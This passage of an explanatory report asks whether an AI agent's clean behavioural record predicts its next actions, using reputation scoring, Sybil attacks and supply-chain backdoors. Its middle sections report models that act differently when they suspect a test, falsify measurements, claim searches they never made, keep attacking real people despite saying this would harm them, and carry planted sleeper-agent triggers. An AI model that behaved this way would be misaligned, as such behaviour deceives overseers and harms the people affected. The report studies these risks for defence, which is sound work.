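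For harms rarer than that, counting harm-free runs is mostly impractical. It usually takes less work to narrow the agent's permissions and use behavioural evidence only for the failures that permissions cannot prevent.

### Old, small and easy orders

An agent's performance may change, so many systems give recent orders more weight. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the weight of every earlier outcome by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 each time a new one arrives. If the factor is 1, all outcomes count equally, and if it is 0, only the latest counts.

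Forgetting also limits the expected rate that a record can reach. With a factor of 0.99, even an endless series of clean orders carries the weight of only 100, so the expected rate can never exceed 101/102, or about 0.99. An expected rate of 0.999 requires a factor of about 0.999, and it then takes hundreds of orders to detect that an agent has become worse. A supplier that worries more about sudden changes than rare failures therefore needs a lower factor.

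Cairn halves the weight of evidence every three days and pulls thinly supported scores towards 0.5. By its formula, an agent that receives 100 perfect ratings a day would settle at a score of about 0.994, and it would need roughly 580 a day to reach 0.999. In simulations by Chard and colleagues, final scores differed from agents' true accuracy by 0.017 on average. That error is small enough to separate reliable agents from poor ones, but it is seventeen times the one-in-a-thousand failure rate that the laptop supplier needs to detect.

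Because old evidence fades, the service needs new evidence, and cautious users may stop supplying it. Cairn identified persistent liars almost perfectly when the simulated agents chose partners at random, but hardly any when the agents dealt only with partners above a minimum score, because nobody used the low-rated agents often enough to produce the ratings that would have exposed them.

Orders also differ in their stakes. Jøsang and Ismail let feedback on valuable transactions count for more. If a 10,000-dollar order has a weight of 1 and a 10-dollar pencil order has a weight of 0.001, then 998 clean pencil orders count as about one order, and the agent's expected rate is 0.67 rather than 0.999. Weighting works less well for severe failures. Suppose the supplier counts an emptied bank account as 100 bad orders. About 101,000 clean orders would still bring the agent's expected rate back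 to 0.999, although many suppliers would never want to deal with it again. The supplier would do better to count such failures separately, with their own limit.

The type of task matters most when some tasks are much easier than others. Suppose the purchasing agent has placed 1,000 orders without a mistake, of which 990 were repeat orders from familiar suppliers and ten went to new ones. Its overall expected success rate is 0.999. But for a supplier that has never dealt with the agent, the relevant record is the ten orders to new suppliers, which gives a rate of only 11/12, or about 0.92. That would be enough for laptops that cost 8,000 dollars, where the threshold is 0.8, but not for laptops that cost 9,990 dollars.

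Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only "simple, low-risk tasks". They suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed statements about particular skills, such as translating legal documents. This makes the record more relevant but leaves less evidence for each skill. If the supplier distinguishes ten types of order and wants 95% confidence about each, it needs 30,000 clean orders instead of 3,000. It is reasonable to count some evidence from one type towards another, but someone has to show that success at one predicts success at the other.

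Jøsang and Ismail recount a real case that combines several of these weaknesses. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built up through honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

### The OpenA2A trust score

Fane (2026), in *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, proposes to turn observations into a score between 0 and 1. An identity provider, a server that manages agents' identities, calculates the score from nine factors, and the agent cannot report its own score.

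| Factor | Weight | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Verification status | 25% | How often signature checks succeed |
| Uptime | 15% | Responses to health checks |
| Action success | 15% | Share of actions completed |
| Security alerts | 15% | Active alerts, weighted by severity |
| Compliance | 10% | Adherence to a framework |
| Execution isolation | 10% | How well the agent's process is separated from others |
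| Age and history | 5% | Length and content of the operating history |
| Drift | 3% | Consistency with earlier behaviour |
| User feedback | 2% | Ratings from people |

For each factor, the provider multiplies the weight, the score and a confidence value that depends on how much data exists, then adds up the results. A total below 0.25 blocks the agent, and one of 0.90 or more makes it eligible for sensitive work such as financial operations. Attempts to exceed declared capabilities carry a penalty of between 2% and 20%, depending on severity.

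Fane calls the result behavioural trust, but signature checks and uptime make up 40% of it, and neither shows whether an agent orders sensibly. An agent that completed only half its actions but had perfect marks on everything else would score 0.925 and qualify for financial work. If it completed none, it would score 0.85, still in the band for normal operations. An order for the wrong laptops would probably count as a success, since the input records whether the agent completed the action.

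The provider's treatment of missing data could lower an agent's score after it acts successfully. The provider leaves out any factor with no data and shares its weight among the others, so a new agent that has never acted could score 1.0 if its other factors were perfect. After a few successful actions, the provider might have a confidence of 0.1 in the action factor. Taken literally, the formula would then give 0.865, and the agent would lose its eligibility for financial work.

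The draft does not justify the weights or report any test of whether agents with higher scores behave better. Fane first posted it to the IETF in July 2026. It is an individual proposal and has no formal standing there.

### Agent Reliability Profiles

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) refuse to combine the results in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* into one score. Their working draft, circulated that September, comes largely from the non-profit MLCommons. Hsu is a former acting head of one of the main US bank regulators.

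A Profile describes one deployed agent, including its model, tools and credentials. It contains a claim that tests can disprove. The claim covers how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls surround it. For example, a bank might claim that its purchasing agent reliably drafts orders for office equipment, that a person approves each order, and that the agent's credentials cannot be used to move money.

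The bank can support the claim at three levels. At Level 1, it compiles its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified outsider runs and signs the same tests. Each of the four parts gets its own level, and the lowest is the level of the whole Profile. If the bank has only asserted that people really approve the orders, the Profile is at Level 1, even if outsiders have tested the other three parts.

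Evidence of human approval comes from how reviewers behave as well as how the agent is configured. If a bank sets its agent to wait for a person's approval, but the logs show that people approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than the bank claims. They also suggest adding harmless but wrong proposals to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

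Tests produce separate figures for measures such as task success, consistency and attempts at prohibited actions. Some conditions are floors, which the agent must meet no matter how well it does otherwise. In a worked example of a coding agent, one floor is that it attempts no catastrophic action during testing. Floors prevent a good average from hiding a serious failure, such as emptying a bank account.

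Confidence in a floor depends on the number of runs behind it. By the rule of three, an agent that attempts nothing catastrophic in 100 runs could still do so in up to about three of every 100. Hsu and colleagues require repeated runs but leave the number as a question for research. Their Profiles do specify when the evidence expires, which in the worked examples is after a month or when the model, tools or controls materially change.

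Nobody has yet shown that Profiles predict incidents. The draft calls its next step "empirical", starting with Profiles of real deployments, and one of its research questions is which measures best predict real failures.

### One record and many thresholds

Two suppliers can read the same record and reasonably reach opposite decisions. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this by separating reputation, an agent's public and verifiable history, from trust, a private threshold that each delegator sets for a particular task. A public label such as "eligible for financial work" cannot reflect those thresholds, because whoever assigns it does not know what each supplier stands to lose.

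An agent's history could include whether it finished each task, what resources it used, whether it met deadlines and constraints, and how the delegator judged the result. Tomašev and colleagues also consider scoring how an agent works by the clarity of its reasoning and its compliance with safety rules. Such scores could reveal a careless method before it causes a failure, but they acknowledge that the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

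The record then determines how much freedom an agent gets. An agent with little history might face a cap on transaction value and mandatory oversight, and a sudden drop in reputation would cancel its active permissions. A supplier, for example, could accept 100-dollar orders from a newcomer and raise the limit as payments arrive, which keeps L low while evidence accumulates. Tomašev and colleagues give no formula for the limits and report no experiment, so each supplier would have to decide how many paid orders justify a higher limit.

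## When does a good record fail to predict what an agent does next?

Any prediction based on a clean record depends on the next order being placed under the same conditions as the earlier ones. Three thousand good orders are strong evidence if the same agent keeps receiving the same kinds of request, but much weaker evidence if the provider has since replaced the model, or if the agent behaved well because it recognised a test. The good orders may even be part of a fraud, in which the buyer pays for small orders until a supplier offers it enough credit to be worth stealing.

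### Updates, settings and new tasks

A provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured such a change in ChatGPT-5. In October 2025 they held 20-turn conversations with it through the API, using another model to play a user drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. They compared the results with a mid-August benchmark run with the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name. In August, harmful behaviour such as encouraging a delusion was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as disagreeing with the user. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and different people ran the August test, but ChatGPT-4o gave much the same results both times, so the comparison was probably sound.

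That change was for the better, so a record from August would have been too pessimistic. Other changes last only days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to several chatbots twice a day. On several days Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its judgements shifted on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 answered markedly more neutrally on five days in the week before its successor's release. A supplier that sampled either model once a month could have missed the change.

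An agent's behavior can also depend on its operator's settings. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an operator can switch this off to save time and money. After training on harmful answers only, the model gave harmful advice on 7% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 54% with it off. The weights were the same in both cases, so their hashes would have matched.

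Good conduct in one kind of work may not carry over to another. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks to get reward. Safety training on chat-style prompts then made the model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

One remedy is to let the record expire when the set-up changes, as Hsu and colleagues' Profiles do, and to count the settings as part of the set-up. But the agent must then build a new record after every change. The purchasing agent needs a month to collect 3,000 clean orders, so if the provider updated the model every month, the record would expire just as it was completed.

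Asking the old and new versions the same questions and comparing their answers takes less work. With 180 questions, Kaplan's version of this method could at best detect a shift of about 3 percentage points. That would catch a large change, but the laptop supplier needs to detect a change of a tenth of a point. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions, so detecting a shift one-thirtieth the size would take about 900 times as many, though fewer if both versions rarely failed.

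### Behaviour under test

Some models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that such remarks became more common during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives more detail on this stage, which rewarded o3 for succeeding at difficult tasks and came before any safety training. Researchers tested versions of the model from different points in the stage for honesty and obedience, using tests that were not part of the training. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

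Those figures come from one training run and count only what the model wrote down. OpenAI has seen a similar rise in newer runs in a broader category it calls metagaming. Metagaming covers any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, whether or not the model concludes it is being tested.

In one test, the model recorded measurements and had an incentive to falsify those above a limit. At the end of the stage, it reasoned about oversight in 54.9% of runs and misbehaved in 95.2%. In the released model, these figures had fallen to 2.7% and 0.7%. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell whether the later training taught the model to be honest or to stop writing about oversight.

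Newer models can often recognise a test when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each at random, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest models 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. At each of the three companies whose closed models they compared, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open models also distinguish tests from real use in their internal computations.

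A model may recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. OpenAI found that o3's remarks about being tested affected how often it misbehaved, but in a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, cited by Kaplan, such remarks made little difference. At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Suspecting a test can also make an agent behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI cyber-security exercise. The model had written that its targets were simulated, often for reasons that did not support the conclusion. To find out how much this belief mattered, the AISI team recreated the situation with simulated tools. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the agent's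 history with a summary, and the team edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They then either asked the model about the target or let it continue the task.

With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task instead, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 pieces in the summary. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. A supplier that had interviewed this model about its conduct would have got good answers, but they would not have predicted what it did.

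The best available response is to make tests hard to distinguish from ordinary work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with real ChatGPT conversations that users have allowed it to use. The researchers remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests as tests. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and its rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that.

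The method also produces forecasts that anyone with the later data can check. Across several GPT-5 releases, when the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by at least half, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were, on average, no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They also point out that a replay of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million.

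An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its tools act on a world that has since changed. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, giving it the original session and a copy of the code. A third model tried to tell the real session from the simulated one and was wrong 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A marketplace could probably do something similar with old purchasing sessions, but a single supplier has only its own side of each deal.

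Outside testers, who usually lack real traffic, have made less progress. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) only partly closed the gap in realism between automated audits and real use. One of its methods made audits more realistic and drew out less misconduct than a baseline using the same amount of compute. The artificial scenarios may have provoked misconduct that would never occur in practice, or the realistic ones may have given the model fewer chances to misbehave.

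### Sleeper agents and readings from inside the model

Someone may also have trained an agent to behave well until it meets a trigger. In an Anthropic-led study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. A record collected only from the 2023 prompts would have shown none of these flaws. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against examples of the misconduct sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safer in tests.

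The experiment showed that a planted trigger can survive safety training, but it didn't show that models develop triggers without help. Later work has focused on detection. Within months, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly when these models would misbehave, using their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works. They warned that deception nobody had planted might look different.

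Readings of a model's internal activations can reveal a change that does not show in its answers. Kaplan took such readings with software by Nghiem and colleagues, which finds patterns of activation associated with particular traits and tracks how far a model moves along them. The readings moved steadily as the share of harmful medical advice in training grew, but with reasoning on, the model's answers barely changed until the share reached 90%. At 75%, the model with reasoning on declined chances to expand its own resources as often as a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it declined them 30 percentage points less often.

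The readings therefore pointed to a danger that an ordinary test would have missed. But they would have been a misleading forecast for an operator that always left reasoning on, because the 75% model behaved well in that setting. They are best used as a reason to test more widely. Kaplan's results also come from two small models that he altered on purpose.

Activations can also help with the problem of test awareness. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, so they too were looking for behaviour they had created themselves. By adjusting the model's activations, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users.

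The supplier can't do any of this because it has no access to the buyer's model. A laboratory with access could take the readings and sign the results. A clean reading still wouldn't prove that the model had no trigger, because some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who can inspect every weight.

### When cheating is worth more than a good name

A buyer can also have a perfect record because it has not yet had a good enough reason to cheat. Suppose each honest order is worth 10 dollars to the buyer. It values a dollar from its next order at 99 cents today, a dollar from the one after that at about 98 cents, and so on. The discount reflects both impatience and the chance that the two companies stop trading for some other reason. If the supplier never deals again with a buyer that has cheated it, cheating once costs the buyer

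$$10\,(0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + \dots) = \frac{10 \times 0.99}{1 - 0.99} = 990$$

The buyer's reputation with this supplier is worth 990 dollars, so cheating pays when it brings in over 990 dollars more than honest dealing on the same order. If the buyer keeps the ten laptops and doesn't pay, it saves 10,000 dollars, so its reputation doesn't protect the supplier on that order. Each honest order would have to be worth about 101 dollars to the buyer for its reputation to outweigh that gain.

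This condition does not depend on the number of past orders. A buyer with 3,000 clean orders has the same incentive to cheat as one with 30, and it may have better opportunities because suppliers now give it more credit. The incentive grows if cheating is hard to detect. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the expected cost of a theft is only 99 dollars. And if the buyer knows that an order will be its last, it has no reason to protect its good name on that order.

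The backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression package that many Linux systems depend on, followed years of useful work. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the package in 2021 and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing hidden code that would have let the holder of a particular private key run commands on affected servers. The release carried Jia Tan's valid signature. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the code that March while investigating why some logins took half a second longer than usual. It had not yet reached most stable versions of Linux.

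The postmark-mcp package was a smaller fraud of the same type. It let agents send email through the Postmark service and worked as described up to version 1.0.15. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added a line of code that secretly copied every email to an outside address. Postmark had not published the package, so a check on the publisher might have warned users. That check would not have helped with XZ Utils, because the attacker really was a maintainer.

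XZ Utils and postmark-mcp are evidence about operators, and a supplier should be cautious about inferring a model's motives from them. In both cases a person had the incentive and the software carried out that person's plan. Similarly, in the laptop order, the 990 dollars is the operator's temptation, because the operator keeps the laptops and loses the good name. The language model has no share in the laptops or the reputation. A model could come to behave well only when it expects monitoring, which is one of OpenAI's worries about metagaming, but that requires no plan to build a reputation and then exploit it.

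Raising the order limit slowly keeps the losses from an incompetent agent's mistakes small. It is also the usual defence against a dishonest operator, but it works against one only while the amount at risk stays below the value of future trade, which is 990 dollars here. The limit must also apply to the buyer's total unpaid balance. If payment is due after 30 days, a buyer that places one 900-dollar order a day could owe 27,000 dollars before it misses a payment.

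This also means that a long clean record alone is not a reason to raise the limit. If each order becomes worth 20 dollars to the buyer, its good name is worth 1,980 dollars and the supplier can safely extend more credit. But the supplier has to guess that figure, and the buyer has an incentive to exaggerate it. Tomašev and colleagues' version of this defence is untested, and Jia Tan's years of patient work suggest that a determined attacker can outlast a schedule that depends only on time.

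### Many agents on one model

A supplier may deal with a hundred purchasing agents, each from a different company. If they all run on the same model, a single faulty update or a new attack text could mislead all of them on the same day.

Suppose each agent orders ten laptops a day at the thin margin, and one order in a thousand goes bad. The supplier will average one bad order every ten days. If the agents fail independently, it will rarely see two on the same day. If they always fail together, it will lose nothing on 999 days out of a thousand and 999,000 dollars on the other. Each agent's failure rate is the same in both cases, so the supplier cannot tell them apart by reading the agents' records one at a time.

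Related failures also reduce the value of a large record. Survey statisticians use a simple correction for this. If *n* observations come in groups of *m*, and any two in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

An operator with a thousand copies of an agent could collect 300,000 clean orders in three days, but all the orders on one day are exposed to the same updates and attacks. If the correlation between same-day orders were only 0.01, an invented figure, each day's 100,000 orders would count as about 100 independent ones. The three days would then count as 300 orders and support a failure rate of one in 100 instead of one in 100,000.

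Dealing with agents that run on different models should help, but perhaps less than the supplier hopes. Järviniemi and colleagues repeated their experiment with other models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Six of the seven often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, and the researchers think it may have done better partly because it suspected it was being tested. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. These findings come from one scenario, and models that share a weakness may not all fail at the same time. Still, the findings are consistent with the competition in which one family of injected texts worked on nine models.

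When agents share weaknesses, a failure in one can serve as a warning about the rest. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes a way to pass on such warnings in mobile phone networks, where one company's agents often depend on another company's tools. At present, a vendor that notices its tool giving bad recommendations may restrict it internally while other companies' agents continue to use it. Under the proposal, each tool would have a published trust level that falls as its behaviour gets worse, and everyone who depends on the tool would be notified. A restricted tool could regain full trust only after a period of monitored use.

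In simulations by Sharma and colleagues, the notices reduced how long a faulty tool could spread damage from hours to little more than the time it takes to deliver a message. Nobody has yet shown this in a working network, where a vendor might be slow to notice a fault or reluctant to announce it. A notice is also sent only after at least one observed failure, so it would come too late for the supplier if all hundred purchasing agents placed their bad orders in the same minute.

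## Can a record of behaviour be kept without strong identity?

A record of 3,000 clean orders helps the supplier only if the supplier can tell that the next order comes from the same agent. It doesn't need to know the legal name of the agent's operator. Moore (2018) makes this distinction for online debate, where a durable identity must stay the same over time in a particular setting but need not be a real name. A pseudonymous key is durable in this sense as long as its holder keeps signing every order with it.

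When new names are free, an operator with a bad record can drop its name and start again under another, and an operator that wants a good record can invent many reviewers to provide one. Signatures don't prevent either, because every new name can have a valid key.

### Shedding a bad name

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells the case of a woman who faked an eating disorder in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved on to other groups with new stories. To stop users from escaping their records in this way, eBay carried their feedback over whenever they changed names, but anyone could register again with a new email address.

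An agent has little reason to protect its reputation if it can get a new name for free. If the buyer whose good name was worth 990 dollars can cheat, return the next day under a new name and get the same terms, it loses none of that value. The supplier therefore has to give newcomers worse terms.

Friedman and Resnick calculate how much worse. In their model, a large population of players meets in random pairs each round. If both players cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1, and if both cheat, both get 0. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history of every name, but nobody can tell whether a new name belongs to a new player.

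If names are permanent, players can cooperate nearly all the time by punishing only those who misbehaved in the previous round. Offenders can escape this punishment if players can change their names freely. The players could instead agree to all stop cooperating after a single offence, but then one malicious player or one accidental offence would end cooperation for everyone.

A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to pay dues. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who cheats the newcomer with probability q. When mistakes are rare, a newcomer can expect 1 − 2q(1 − α) in its first round, and an established player can expect 1 + qα. The difference, q(2 − α), is the price of returning under a new name. A cheat pays it only if it is still playing in the next round, which has probability 1 − α, and the price must cancel the one extra point that cheating earns:

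$$(1-\alpha)\,q\,(2-\alpha) = 1$$

If a tenth of the players leave each round (α = 0.1), q is about 0.58, so established players cheat newcomers in more than half of their meetings. The average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement does noticeably better when names are free, the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Newcomers who have done nothing wrong bear the loss, although those who stay recover part of it from later newcomers.

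The supplier could collect its dues as a joining fee. A buyer that cheated would then have to pay the fee again one order later to trade under a new name, so a fee of 500 dollars would deter thefts of up to 495 dollars. Restoring the full 990 dollars of protection would require a fee of 1,000 dollars, which is everything an honest newcomer could expect to gain from the trade. Limiting newcomers to small orders is gentler, but Friedman and Resnick find it less efficient than dues paid to established players, because a low limit prevents worthwhile trade while a fee only transfers money. When buyers differ in wealth, however, a fee high enough to deter rich buyers from cheating may keep out poor ones.

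Friedman and Resnick therefore propose pseudonymous names that can't be replaced. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies one name per person in each marketplace. It uses a blind signature, which lets it sign a name without seeing it, much as signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper also signs the letter inside. The intermediary doesn't learn which name the person holds. Everyone else can still be sure that the holder can't get a second certified name in that marketplace.

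This scheme still needs strong identity at one point, because the intermediary has to recognise someone who applies twice. For agents, the limit would have to apply to operators, since one person can start a thousand agents. Even then, an operator could register several companies and apply through each.

### Inventing the witnesses

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities to gain influence in a system. John Douceur showed in 2002 that a system without a central authority to vouch for identities can't rule this attack out except under unrealistic assumptions. In the laptop order, the buyer might set up fifty imaginary suppliers and have each report that the purchasing agent always pays on time.

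Some ways of calculating reputation resist Sybil attacks better than others. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function is safe from them. A function is symmetric if relabelling the participants leaves the reputations unchanged (Traupman, *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*). Such a score, like a plain average, depends only on the pattern of who rated whom.

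An attacker can defeat a symmetric scoring function by copying the whole marketplace. Suppose the best agent has a score of 0.99. The attacker creates one false agent for every real one and reproduces the same ratings between them. The copy of the best agent then has the same place in the pattern of ratings as the original, so a symmetric function must give it 0.99 too.

A score can avoid this by starting from a particular participant. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which scores based on paths or flows through the network resist false identities. For example, a supplier could count a stranger's ratings only to the extent that someone it already trusts vouches for the stranger. The false marketplace then contributes nothing, because nobody the supplier trusts has vouched for anyone in it. However, two suppliers may get different scores for the same agent, and a supplier with no contacts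 gets no scores. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) argue in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* for stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's in systems where participants do work for one another, such as file-sharing networks.

### ERC-8004 in its first months

ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for agents that have never dealt with each other, lets anyone register an agent or rate one. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

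The standard defines three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which its owner can transfer, and a link to a file describing its services. In the reputation registry, any account can rate an agent except those belonging to the agent's owner or an authorised operator. A rating consists of a number and up to two free-text tags. The reviewer may attach proof of payment, but the registry neither requires nor checks it. A validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found none in operation on these blockchains.

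| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
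| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The abstract describes the 3%, 4% and 15% as agents with a live endpoint, meaning an address where the agent responds, but the analysis behind those figures counts agents whose files declare a service, which is a weaker test. Most of the other registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% have no link to a file.

The ratings are hard to interpret because the number can mean anything. Some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, even under the same tag. On Base, 730 ratings were revenue figures. The registry's summary is a plain average, so one extreme number can outweigh a long record. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

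Hardly any ratings come with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. Between 98.7% and 100% of them, depending on the blockchain, include neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Because reviewers might have paid without saying so, Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments by reviewers on Base, and found that only 6.2% had ever sent the kind of transfer that agents' customers normally use.

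A false rating costs little, but so far there is little to steal. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents, which is still 259 times the cost of a rating. On each blockchain, one top rating would raise the median agent's average above 90.

### How reliable is the Sybil count?

Xiong and colleagues identified Sybils by tracing each reviewer's blockchain account back to whoever first funded it. A new account needs some currency to pay transaction fees, so another account has to send it some. The researchers flagged reviewers who shared a funding source, even across blockchains. They ignored smart contracts as sources, because many unrelated people may receive money through the same contract.

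The same objection applies to exchanges, the companies where most people buy cryptocurrency. An exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one ordinary account, and the stated rule does not exclude such accounts. A company that gives new users a little currency would also make them look like one person. The main analysis does not estimate how many innocent reviewers the rule flags.

The funding rule can also miss false reviewers. A careful attacker could fund each account from a different source. A less careful one could use a smart contract, as one operator on Base apparently did for 80 reviewers. Each reviewer gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and all but one then stopped sending transactions. The rule alone would have missed this group, which Xiong and colleagues found by tracing who had operated the contract.

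The behaviour of the largest groups of reviewers supports the claim that they were coordinated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common source wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total there, and 73% of these gave a score of 70. But coordinated reviewers need not be dishonest, since an automated service that rates thousands of agents from several accounts would produce a similar pattern. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings had typically raised an agent's average by 11 points, as paid praise would, but on BNB Smart Chain they had lowered it by about 9 points, which is odd for self-promotion.

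The percentages are therefore better evidence of how few reviewers are independent than of how many are frauds. Even if half of the flagged reviewers turned out to be innocent, there would still be reason not to rely on these ratings, because evidence of payment is missing and a rating costs very little to submit.

### Making false names less useful

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes. The registry should distinguish live agents from placeholders, define a scale for each tag, and replace the plain average with a method that limits each reviewer's influence. Each rating should refer to a verifiable payment or task, and influencing a score should cost more when more money depends on it. A default filter should limit the influence of each person or company rather than each account.

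Some of these measures would do little alone. A median resists one extreme number, but rated agents on Base have only about four ratings each. An attacker who added five ratings to an agent with four honest ones would control the median for less than two cents. Requiring proof of payment would raise the cost, but two agents with the same owner can pay each other back and forth and lose only the fees. Limiting each person's influence would be much stronger, but it requires working out which accounts belong to the same person, and an open registry avoids that kind of identity check.

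*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a system that limits the damage from false names without trying to detect them. It protects whoever pays first, so it would suit a buyer that pays for its laptops in advance. The system expresses each agent's trust in another as an amount of money. A buyer can pay a provider only if chains of trust connect them with enough unused capacity, and the payment reserves that capacity until the buyer reports back. If the buyer is satisfied, the capacity is released and the buyer's direct trust in the provider grows by the amount of the payment. If the buyer complains, the capacity is permanently lost.

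Suppose honest agents trust two of an attacker's agents for 10 dollars each. The attacker can create 10,000 more agents that trust one another for 1,000 dollars, but every payment from an honest agent to any of them must still pass through one of the two original links. So honest agents can never have more than 20 dollars at risk with the attacker at one time unless they extend more trust. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 false identities. The amount at risk stayed within the limit, whereas under a policy that counted positive ratings it grew in proportion to the number of identities. The limit follows from the mathematics, so the test mostly confirms that the program implements it correctly.

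Here, a new provider with no contacts can pay dues in a different form, by buying its first trust from one of several founding agents for a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives. An attacker must therefore first spend 10 dollars to put 10 dollars of other people's money at risk in this way.

The limit applies to losses at any one time, not to total losses. If buyers fail to notice a fraud before the deadline for complaints, the capacity becomes free and the attacker can steal again. The founding agents must also be honest. The system turns away much legitimate trade when few participants know each other. In a network that Zhang and colleagues built from real Ethereum transactions, only 50% of sampled payments went through under the most generous settings they report. For another 44%, no combination of routes could have carried the amount. Nearly all payments went through in denser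 artificial networks, so the system might work better in a mature market than in a young one.

### What does a record belong to?

Even when operators are honest and use one name each, they can copy an agent in seconds, change its model or sell it, which creates a difficulty that human reputations mostly avoid. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) describe an attack in which an operator exploits this by registering a valid identity, building a good reputation and then secretly replacing the model with a malicious one. They propose identifying an agent by its model, its behaviour, its cryptographic key and the person who answers for it, all together.

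The supplier could attach its record of the purchasing agent to any of several things, with different results when the agent changes.

| Record attached to | Operator copies the agent | Provider updates the model | Operator rewrites the instructions | Operator sells the agent |
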